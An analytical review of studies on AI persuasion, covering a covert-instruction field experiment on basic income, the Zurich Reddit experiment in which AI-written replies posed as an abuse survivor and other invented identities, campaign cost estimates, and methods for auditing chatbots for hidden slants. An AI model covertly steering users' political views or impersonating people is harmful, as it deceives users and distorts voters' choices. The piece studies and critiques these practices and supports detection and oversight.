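The smaller number of words may not fully explain the weaker effect. People who heard the covert argument at least once heard it in about 2.7 conversations on average. At 54 words per conversation, that is roughly 150 words, or about 70% of the amount in the open conversation, yet the effect was less than a fifth as large. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an average, but it suggests that spreading the words out, or making the argument as an aside to another subject, also mattered.

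Timing probably mattered too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while some people had last heard the covert argument weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.122 SD among people who had given the assistant an opening on the day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had done so in the previous seven days. The researchers did not plan this analysis, but the pattern is what we would expect if each mention had a modest effect that soon faded.

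Secrecy itself was probably not the main obstacle. In the side experiment on social media, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to present social media as good for mental health, not to volunteer any harms, and to steer web searches towards favourable sources. A comparison group's assistant gave a balanced account, and the researchers paid both groups to discuss the subject:

| Test | Hidden aim | Subject set by the researchers | Effect |
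|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income over eight weeks | Yes | No | 0.034 SD |
| Social media | Yes | Yes | 0.168 SD |
| Basic income, open conversation | No | Yes | 0.36 SD |

An assistant with a hidden aim had about five times as much effect when attention was guaranteed as it did in ordinary use. This comparison is loose because the subjects and control conditions differed, and because the researchers did not preregister the social media test. To properly separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the choice of subject, researchers would have to assign both at random in one experiment on one policy.

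*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* shows how to randomise the choice of subject. In that 2026 trial, people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some received a set topic each day, either personal or non-personal, and others could discuss anything. Adding a covert instruction for a random half of each group would show how much the instruction's effect depends on researchers choosing the subject.

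### Whether repetition helps

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people's views shifted more when they heard the argument more often. A count of persuasive conversations would have depended partly on what people chose to talk about. The researchers therefore replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the covert instruction switched on, and recorded how often the assistant would have raised basic income.

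People in the top third for predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for people in the bottom third. The covert assistant's effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings, and the researchers conclude that extra conversations did not persuade people more.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. If the effect rose in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. The standard error was 0.018 SD for the whole sample, which implies a standard error of about 0.044 SD for the difference between those thirds. The test would therefore usually miss an effect that grew in proportion to the number of conversations.

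The overall average combines two directions of argument that had different results. The covert assistant moved opponents of basic income 0.057 SD towards it and supporters 0.022 SD away from it. The open conversation moved supporters more than opponents, by 0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD. So the covert effect was about a quarter of the open one when the assistant argued for basic income, and about a twentieth when it argued against.

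The models' behavior may explain part of this difference. They argued covertly for basic income more easily than against it, and when arguing against it they often described its benefits first. The comparison between the two directions was unplanned, and the covert estimates are small enough that chance could explain the difference. But nearly two-thirds of the covert group had an assistant arguing against basic income, so the average of 0.034 SD mostly reflects that weaker version.

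### What users noticed

Even this cautious assistant had some downside for its operator. Compared with the control group, people with the covert assistant rated it 0.12 SD higher for seeming biased and 0.13 SD higher for seeming to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it. Each difference was 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

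Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying this could lose customers, but their evidence supports this only weakly. After correction for multiple comparisons, all four results have a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. A combined score for the whole set of questions was 0.08 SD worse for the covert assistant (p = 0.052). Trust ratings did not differ detectably between the groups.

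People with the covert assistant also sent about as many messages as everyone else. This is only weak evidence that they were content, because the researchers paid them for ten conversations a week. Participants held about eight a week on average, so the payment probably drove much of the use. A better test would be to stop the payments and record who keeps using the assistant.

A determined company could use a more forceful instruction. To estimate whether users would like such replies less, the researchers took 437 opening messages to which the covert assistant had replied by mentioning basic income, and generated new replies using the more forceful instruction from the open conversation. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert reply higher than the forceful one in 67% of cases. No user saw the forceful replies in those conversations, so this is only a prediction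 of what customers would prefer.

### How far the result can be trusted

The conclusion that the covert assistant had any effect depends on the one-sided test. There is much stronger evidence that its effect was far smaller than the open conversation's. When the researchers compared the two groups directly after the final chat, the difference was 0.31 SD, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.37.

Because the follow-up survey was cancelled, only the social media test offers a hint of how long the covert effect might have lasted. The effect in that test had fallen to 0.10 SD after three weeks, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for the next five weeks, and was down to 0.03 SD, no longer distinguishable from zero, after about nine weeks. The most persistent change was in whether people believed that scientists consider social media harmful. Eight weeks after the researchers removed the instruction,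 people who had heard the one-sided case were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists do.

Repeated surveys may have weakened the effect of both persuasive treatments. By the final survey, participants had answered the same basic income question about a dozen times, and people who remember their usual answer may repeat it. In an earlier test on a separate paid sample of 1,000 people, single conversations about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters. The samples also differed in other ways, so the repeated surveys are only one possible reason for the gap.

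The voters were also unusual. About one in 1,600 of the people the researchers emailed ended up in the experiment. Of these participants, 51.5% were registered Democrats and 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 39% and 72% of all registered voters in the three states. They had all agreed to join a study where they might encounter persuasive information, and this may have made them more wary.

Most importantly, the researchers tested only one restrained instruction on one policy. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, give it slanted sources, or tilt its answers on many subjects at once. Velez and colleagues predict that outside auditors would have more chances to notice a broader effort, and that effects would be smaller on issues where people have firmer opinions. Both predictions are reasonable, but this experiment did not test them.

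Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concluding that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world because there is no evidence of it there. But Velez and colleagues needed 2,566 people, random assignment and several earlier measures of each person's opinion to detect an effect of 0.034 SD. Nobody watching an election from outside would notice an effect that small, so the lack of visible cases can rule out only much larger effects.

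### Assistants that remember their users

Four weeks is a short time to build trust, and a chatbot that has known someone for years might persuade them more easily. Google DeepMind ran a preregistered trial of one ingredient of such a relationship. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had people discuss their personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The 992 people who completed the trial had one of three versions:

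- a chatbot with summaries of their earlier conversations
- a chatbot with a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about their life and personality
- a chatbot with no information about them

People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness rose at about the same rate in all three groups, as did ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these increases to repeated exposure, which is plausible. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not separate the effect of exposure from other changes over time, such as growing used to the survey questions, which could explain some of the rise.

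Some results were less reassuring. Disclosure of personal information increased faster over the five days among people whose chatbot remembered them than among people with the impersonal version, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. In a final task, they also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. These analyses were exploratory and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons, so the results are tentative until they are tested again.

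After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon can feel intrusive. That cannot explain the result in the memory group, because on the first day the chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember. The researchers acknowledge in a note that both personalised versions had extra instructions on how to personalise, whose wording may have caused the difference.

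The trial can't show whether memory makes covert persuasion more effective, because the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone. The researchers also planned for 380 people per group to detect effects of 0.3 SD, but ended up with about 330, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues found. To test how memory affects covert persuasion, researchers could randomly assign half of the people with a covert assistant to a version that forgets each conversation.

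### The experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a community of almost four million users on the discussion site Reddit. People there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. Without telling anyone, the researchers used AI to write replies and posted them under accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people.

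Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains that they wanted to escape the artificial setting of studies with paid participants who know they are being observed. They assigned each post at random to one of three versions of the AI. For every reply, the software wrote 16 drafts, had an AI judge pick the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay:

| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% range |
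|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with only the post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The draft describes the AI as three to six times as persuasive as humans, but the researchers randomised only the choice between AI versions. Human users chose for themselves which posts to answer, and many probably made little effort. The software skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events.

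Counting deltas also doesn't measure a treatment effect, because posters receive many replies, and someone who gave the AI a delta might otherwise have given it to a person who made the same point later. To measure what the AI added, the researchers would have had to leave a random set of posts without an AI reply and compare how often posters in each set changed their minds. Even then, a delta can mark a small concession, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted.

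The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. Posters may have been more likely to delete a discussion that annoyed them. If none of the deleted posts produced a delta and deletion was equally common in every group, the personalised AI's rate would be about 8% instead of 18%.

Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticises the lack of controls for deleted posts, bots and the way the delta system works. Bots are a bigger problem for the comparison with humans than for the comparison between AI versions, because random assignment spreads them evenly across the versions, while some of the "human" replies may have come from other people's AI.

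The most informative comparison is between the two versions of the AI that differed only in whether they had a profile of the poster. Software inferred each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The version with these profiles did better by 1.2 percentage points, but with about 160 posts in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that this intrusion made the AI more persuasive.

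### The dispute over consent

The researchers first told the community's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told users the following month. The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the moderators' announcement. The AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Using these false identities was clearly deceptive persuasion, and it also damaged the experiment, because nobody can tell whether posters responded to the argument or to the false identity.

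The researchers argued that posters in this community ask for arguments against their views, so the persuasion itself was welcome, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also said that a researcher had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the community's ban on undisclosed AI.

Users had agreed to hear from people who disagreed with them, but not to let software profile them and invent an abuse victim to persuade them. The profiling instructions given to the AI falsely stated that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

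The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project and told the researchers that it was exceptionally challenging. The committee recommended that they justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules, but it had no power to enforce this advice. The moderators say the researchers later switched from the values-based arguments in their original plan to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

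Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university that ran the experiment gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. After Reddit announced it was preparing legal demands, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish.

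The moderators argue that the experiment was unnecessary because OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the community's discussions. That method avoids experimenting on users, but it can't show whether an AI changes the mind of someone who is defending their own opinion in public. The stronger reply to the Zurich team is that Velez and colleagues hid an AI's aim in everyday use with participants' consent. Participants knew that the study might expose them to persuasive information, but not on which subject or whether their own assistant was involved.

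This kind of general consent can distort a study's results if it makes people more suspicious. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly varying how prominently the consent form mentions persuasion. If people who read the more prominent warning respond to the AI in much the same way as everyone else, suspicion probably isn't distorting the results by much.

Getting consent from individuals doesn't fulfill all of researchers' obligations to a community, because a covert experiment can also damage the trust of users who never saw an AI comment. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people in r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the experiment's AI comments after their release, suggests that future guidelines may need to require researchers to consult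 communities and disclose AI authorship, and to forbid impersonation.

Researchers would lose little from a ban on invented identities, since they can test an AI's arguments without them. Labelling every AI comment would make it impossible to study undisclosed AI. As a compromise, moderators could announce that some replies during a certain period will come from AI, without marking which, and let users opt out. The moderators say they would have refused the Zurich experiment, but they have helped other researchers who approached them beforehand.

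Participants also need to learn the truth soon afterwards. Costello and colleagues had a chatbot correct its false claims about conspiracy theories before participants left the study. In the personalisation trial, Akbulut and colleagues explained the experiment to everyone at the end, including people who had dropped out, and let them have their data deleted. Some people in r/ChangeMyView waited months to learn that an AI posing as an abuse survivor had answered them.

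## Estimating how many people are reached and moved

An experiment measures an average effect on its participants. To estimate how many voters or buyers the same persuasion would move outside the study, researchers multiply four quantities:

People moved = people using the system × share who meet the persuasive content × effect on those who do × share of the effect that lasts until the decision

Suppose a company has 10 million users who will vote in a referendum on basic income, and it adds the hidden instruction that Velez and colleagues tested for eight weeks. The instruction brought the argument to about 51% of people. Its average effect of one percentage point on the yes/no question works out at about two points among those who heard it. Suppose also that the vote takes place a month later and a quarter of the effect survives, which is roughly what Lin and colleagues found when they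 recontacted American voters:

10,000,000 × 0.51 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 25,500 votes

This figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the one-point effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so even if the other three numbers were exactly right, the projection could range from a loss of 40,000 votes to a gain of about 92,000.

It is also easy to count exposure twice. The one-point figure is an intention-to-treat effect, which already reflects the 51% exposure rate, so multiplying it by 51% would wrongly cut the estimate by about half.

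The number of votes gained also depends on which side the assistant argues for. The covert assistant argued against whatever each person believed, but a company trying to win a referendum would push everyone the same way, and many users would already agree with it. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, but that a chatbot on a person's own side had little effect. In the field experiment, nearly two-thirds of the covert group had an assistant that argued against basic income. If the effect is the same size in both directions, a company campaigning against basic income would gain about 16,000 votes rather than 25,500, and a company campaigning for it would gain about 9,000.

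The calculation is simpler for a shopping assistant because nearly everyone who uses one asks for a recommendation, and people who buy during the chat have no time to forget it. For elections, most of the uncertainty comes from how many users ask about the election and how much of the effect lasts until they vote.

### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that a message can change someone's mind only if the person first receives it and then accepts it. People who are more likely to receive a message are often less likely to accept it. Those who follow politics closely, for example, receive the most messages but also have the firmest opinions and the most reasons to reject what they hear.

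Survey experiments on AI persuasion measure whether people accept a message, but not whether it would reach them outside the study, because researchers pay participants to receive it. In a 2025 study, published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots and adverts persuaded survey participants about equally well. To account for reach, they then estimated what a campaign would have to pay to reach people with each.

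They tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot. They bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, ran the adverts again with an offer of $1 for taking part, and worked out the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. For comparison, they used YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect a month later (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
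|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert, no payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advert, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The last column is the cost per person divided by the effect. For YouTube, that is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

The chatbots look cheaper only because of the third column. In the survey experiment, both methods raised support for the immigration policy by about 13 points at first and 5 points a month later. Chen and colleagues then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey effect a real YouTube advert would keep. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1% for adverts but assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect.

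With the median answer instead, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. Even if adverts kept only 1% of their effect, halving the chatbots' effect would raise the chatbots' cost to between $96 and $148 and remove much of their advantage.

Some difference in the discounts is reasonable, since a person typing replies to a chatbot pays more attention than one waiting for a video to start. The researchers also had a good reason to favour chatbots, because they wanted to know whether chatbots could be a serious new threat. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect and that people on Prolific engaged with the chatbot more than people who came through Meta. But the $48 to $74 is a best case for chatbots, so it isn't good evidence that they are cheaper than adverts.

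### How far a campaign could scale up

A low cost per voter does little for a campaign if it runs out of people to reach. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would have produced about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. From this, Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advert to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes.

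They conclude that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale up, but their figures support this only weakly. A month of YouTube adverts would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, about 0.05% of viewers, and the Meta adverts would win about 0.04%. The two methods are nearly equal because the adverts' effect is severely discounted. With the experts' median answer, the YouTube estimate would be about 294,000 votes, and their conclusion would be much better supported.

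Neither calculation covers a company that already has millions of users. It doesn't have to buy adverts to start a conversation, so its cost per person reached is close to zero. Its reach is limited by how often its users talk about anything political.

### How often people ask chatbots about elections

The best public evidence on this comes from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added figures for Election Day:

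| Subject of the conversation | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |
| Whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% | Not published |

The 0.01% figure is based on only about 25 conversations, so the true share could easily be 50% larger. It is also too narrow a measure of exposure to persuasion. Someone who asks where two candidates stand on rent control hasn't asked for a recommendation, but a slanted answer could still influence their vote. If a company had secretly altered its chatbot, the 0.51% figure would be a better measure of its opportunities to persuade, and the 5.75% figure would be better still if the company wanted to shift opinion on policies as well as candidates.

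The tenfold rise by Election Day means that more people encounter political content, and they do so close enough to voting that its effect has little time to fade. A projection that assumes September's usage and a month of fading would underestimate the influence of the final days.

*Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis of Claude data by Free Systems, found a smaller rise around primary elections, in which parties choose their candidates. It compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that held them later. Politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to 0.5% in May in the eight states, but hardly changed in the others. Free Systems estimates that a primary increases the share of conversations about politics by about 20%. Eight states is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation because only two of the 210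 topics examined rose more in the May states relative to the others.

Free Systems forecast that politics would be the main topic of about 0.7% of conversations in November, as an ordinary share for the season. Anthropic's Election Day figures are far higher, but they do not show that the forecast was wrong, because they count all conversations that touched on politics, on the busiest day of the year. The definition alone can change the estimate more than tenfold, from 0.51% to 5.75% in the same September week.

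Comparing use with the previous presidential election has the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at just over 1% of use in the weeks before that election, but that figure covered all the company's products, including software that other firms had built on Claude.

Surveys measure shares of people rather than of conversations, but pollsters rarely ask about political uses of chatbots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. Those searches could be unrelated to politics. NPR's interviews show that some voters use chatbots to compare candidates, but not how many.

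Claude is also a small part of the market. Polling by the research group Epoch AI found that about 4.3% of American adults had used it in the past week. Claude's users may talk about politics more or less than ChatGPT's, so multiplying the 0.51% by the number of people who use any chatbot would give only a guess.

### A share of conversations is not a share of people

If 0.51% of conversations are about elections, it is tempting to conclude that one user in 200 discusses elections. That would be true only if each person had a single conversation, or if a few people talked about nothing else. The share of people who encounter a subject at least once depends on how many conversations they have:

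Share of people reached = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Here s is the share of conversations that include the subject, and n is the number of conversations per person. The formula assumes that every conversation is equally likely to include the subject.

In the field experiment, the 1,422 people with the covert assistant had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each, and the assistant brought up basic income in 3.4% of them. The formula predicts that 1 − 0.966⁶⁵ = 89% of people would encounter the subject, but only 60% did.

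The formula overestimated how many people were reached because the openings to mention basic income were concentrated among some users. One person asks every few days about rent, redundancy pay and whether AI will take their job, while another asks only for recipes. Some people also have far more conversations than others. The assistant mentioned basic income about 3,100 times, an average of about 3.7 conversations for each person it reached. It never mentioned basic income to the other 40%.

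The same calculation shows how little a share of conversations reveals. Suppose Claude's users also have 65 conversations in eight weeks, and 0.51% of these are about elections:

| How election conversations are spread | Share of users who have at least one |
|---|---|
| A few people talk about nothing else | 0.5% |
| At random | 28% |
| Nobody has more than one | 33% |

If 4.3% of adults use Claude, the share of all adults who discuss elections with it could be anywhere from 0.02% to 1.4%. Anthropic could replace this range with a single number by publishing the share of users who discuss elections, as well as the share of conversations about them.

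Even the share of users would not measure how long people spend on the subject. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through every race on his ballot with ChatGPT. A log might record this as one conversation, just as it would a question about when the polls close.

The number of openings an assistant has to persuade people also depends heavily on the subject. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 4.5% of conversations were about everyday money and work and 1.8% were about economic problems. The war in Iran accounted for 0.7%, the midterms for about 0.7%, immigration for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%. An assistant that waited for a natural opening would have had about one chance to bring up something related to abortion for every 110 chances to discuss money and work.

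### Who receives the message

Multiplying the share of people who receive a message by its average effect gives the right answer only if those people are as easy to persuade as everyone else. Suppose that one chatbot user in ten discusses politics with it. A persuasive conversation would move 2% of these users, who have firm opinions, and 10% of the others. If researchers run a survey experiment in which they pay a cross-section of users to have the conversation, they will find an average effect of 9.2 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 10% who discuss politics gives 0.92 points across all users, but the true figure is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points.

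Velez and colleagues expect this kind of error, because people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged and the hardest to move. That seems likely for a presidential election, but less so for the contests in which people most want help. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests. Someone who has never heard of either candidate for judge has no existing opinion of them, so people who ask about such a race may be easier to move than average. Researchers should measure the effect separately among people who say they would ask a chatbot about that contest.

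Campaigns that contact voters face a different kind of selection, because voters can refuse to engage. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a description of a campaign's attempt to contact them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether a human or an AI chatbot would talk to the voter.

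In both countries, people judged the chatbot less acceptable and less beneficial than the human, and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more likely to say they wanted to avoid future campaign contact, and they thought less of the organisation responsible. People had the same five negative reactions to openly persuasive outreach.

But the AI label had no clear effect on the sixth outcome, willingness to take part, which bears most directly on exposure. Persuasive intent reduced willingness in the UK but not clearly in the US. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI outreach could damage a campaign's reputation than that people would refuse to talk to an AI. Participants were also judging an imagined encounter, whereas the Meta adverts measured refusal more directly. More than 99% of people who saw the $1 offer did not hold even a two-message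 conversation.

### When rivals answer back

A projection for one campaign also has to allow for the other side. If two campaigns' chatbots each move 3% of the people they reach, and one reaches 6% of voters while the other reaches 4%, the first campaign's net gain is only 0.06 percentage points:

0.03 × (0.06 − 0.04) = 0.0006

Dividing advertising spending by the cost of persuading one voter can give an implausibly high count of people persuaded. According to AEI, an American think tank, campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political adverts in 2024. That would have bought 19 million votes at $100 per persuaded voter, or about 270 million at the $7 implied by the experts' median answer, which is more than Americans have cast in any election. Much of the persuasion must have cancelled out, and the tenth advert a person sees surely achieves less than the first. Some of the money will also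 have gone on fundraising rather than persuasion.

AEI argues that cheap chatbots will help campaigns with little money compete with richer ones. If so, they could make the contest more even rather than give either side a large advantage. A hidden instruction in a popular assistant is harder to counter, because rival campaigns don't know about it and have no comparable product.

### Whether small effects matter

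Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, thinks fears about AI's effect on elections are exaggerated. He points out in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that people made similar claims about microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor adverts, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and that later research largely debunked them. As reasons for doubt, he cites the difficulty of getting people's attention, their firm political views, their distrust of political messages and their habit of discounting information they dislike.

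The field experiment strongly supports his point about attention. His point about resistance matters less for a projection than it seems to. Participants in persuasion experiments also dislike being contradicted, so the measured effects already include much of that resistance. The experiments leave out people's freedom to ignore the chatbot or close the window.

Simon worries more that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and news organisations will erode trust in them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people thought less of organisations that used AI for outreach, which is consistent with this worry. But they measured only immediate reactions to a description, not whether people lose trust in democracy over time.

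On the other hand, half a percent of a huge number of conversations is still a great many conversations. According to Free Systems, Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, but this did little to reassure people who worried about a service with billions of users. Campaigns also routinely pay for small effects. Velez and colleagues compare their covert assistant's effect on how favourably people view a candidate to that of a campaign advert, and a company could produce this effect by editing a few lines of text.

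Whether such an effect changes a result depends on how many voters use the altered chatbot and how close the contest is. Take a referendum with a million voters and an effect of one percentage point, with no fading:

| Share of voters using the altered chatbot | Extra yes votes | Largest losing margin it could overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 430 | Just under 860 votes, or 0.09 points |
| 50% | 5,000 | Just under 10,000 votes, or 1 point |

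The margin is twice the number of extra votes because each person who switches adds a yes and removes a no. The first row corresponds to Claude's weekly users. The second would require every major chatbot to push in the same direction, which is much less plausible than one company altering its own chatbot. Both rows are overestimates because they don't exclude users who already agree with the chatbot.

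Small effects are more likely to change a result somewhere among many contests than in any particular one. If the margins in 400 contests were spread evenly from a 20-point defeat to a 20-point win, moving every margin by one point would change about ten results, and moving every margin by 0.09 points would change about one. The company would not need to predict which contests would be close, because the same instruction would reach voters in all of them.

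Simon is therefore probably right that a covert instruction like the one in the field experiment would not change the outcome of an election with a comfortable margin. There is more reason for concern about close contests and about obscure ones, where voters know little, hear few other arguments and are more likely to ask a chatbot what to do. Nobody has yet run the field experiment on a contest of that kind, so a projection for one has to use the effect measured on a policy question that was not on the ballot.

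## What election authorities can detect

An election authority that suspects a chatbot of taking sides can look for slanted answers, a hidden instruction that produces them, or an effect on votes. Slanted answers are the easiest to find because anyone can ask a chatbot questions and save the replies. Outsiders usually can't see a hidden instruction until the company discloses it, either voluntarily or because someone forces it to. The authority cares most about the effect on votes, which is very hard to detect.

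### Why polls miss the effect on votes

Suppose a hidden instruction raises support for one side by one percentage point across the whole electorate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by comparing polls taken before and after, pollsters would need about 39,000 people in each poll. Many polls include about 1,000. Two polls of that size would have about a 7% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, compared with 5% if support had not changed.

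The real effect would probably be smaller, because few voters ask chatbots about elections. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Pew survey from late October 2026 in which 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information. If only those voters move by one point, the electorate moves by 0.08 points, and each poll would need about six million people to detect the change. That figure assumes that all kinds of voters are equally likely to answer pollsters. Some are less likely to, and the resulting error doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

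Comparing how chatbot users and other people vote also doesn't show whether chatbots influenced votes, because the two groups differ to begin with. In a survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Younger and older people vote differently regardless of what chatbots tell them.

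### How to audit a chatbot's answers

An audit is a systematic test of a chatbot's replies by someone outside the company. It starts with questions that voters would ask. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran such an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They asked current and former election officials what voters want to know, then wrote 15 ordinary questions and five leading ones for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish.

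Auditors looking for covert persuasion also need conversations that aren't about politics. The assistant in the basic income experiment tried to persuade people only after they mentioned subjects such as jobs or money, so a list of questions about candidates would not have revealed this.

Many auditors question models through an API, a connection for software developers, because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically. De la Fuente and colleagues did this for five of their six models. But an API may leave out the safeguards and system prompt that the company adds to its own app, and the system prompt could contain a hidden instruction. An authority should therefore test the app. Asking the same questions through the API is also useful, because a slant that appears only in the app suggests that the company added something there. The addition could still be harmless, such as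 a different search tool.

Auditors need to run each question several times because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once and warn readers to treat the differences between models as indicative. On 150 ordinary English questions each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. That five-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points, so the audit doesn't show which model is better.

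Chatbots' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study of 16 million election responses in which statements such as "I am a Democrat" changed the models' answers to varying degrees. Auditors therefore need to test several voter profiles, either by stating the user's politics in the question or by storing that information in the chatbot's memory.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) isolated the effect of memory with open-source software that changes one part of an AI system at a time. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 midterms from the same fixed search results. When the stored memory recorded a preference for a particular publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources with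 misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. Hagar could attribute these changes to the memories because everything else stayed the same. However, the software isn't the ChatGPT or Claude app, so the method cannot show what instructions a company has given its own chatbot.

Auditors have to start recording a chatbot's answers before they suspect anything, because nobody can find out later what it would have answered last month. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for asking chatbots the same questions every week and keeping dated records in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*. Their system does this for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals of prompts about abortion. Refusals returned to their usual level a week later.

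Metaxa and Engler say such changes may reflect a company's internal decisions but do not prove it. Some changes will occur by chance. A system that checks 200 topics a week and flags any change with a p-value below 0.05 will raise about ten false alarms each time, so an alarm is a reason to retest that topic with new questions.

Finally, whoever rates the answers for slant should not know which profile, date or version of the chatbot produced them.

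### How many conversations an audit needs

The covert assistant in the basic income experiment raised the policy in about 3.4% of conversations. If an auditor holds n realistic conversations with it, the chance of seeing the message is:

Chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − 0.034)ⁿ

The chance of seeing the message at least once reaches 95% after 87 conversations. A message that appears in one conversation in a thousand would require nearly 3,000 conversations for the same chance. An auditor who guesses the subject needs far fewer. In Velez and colleagues' trial run, where many conversations were about economics or politics, the message appeared in 23% to 30% of conversations, so 9 to 12 would have been enough.

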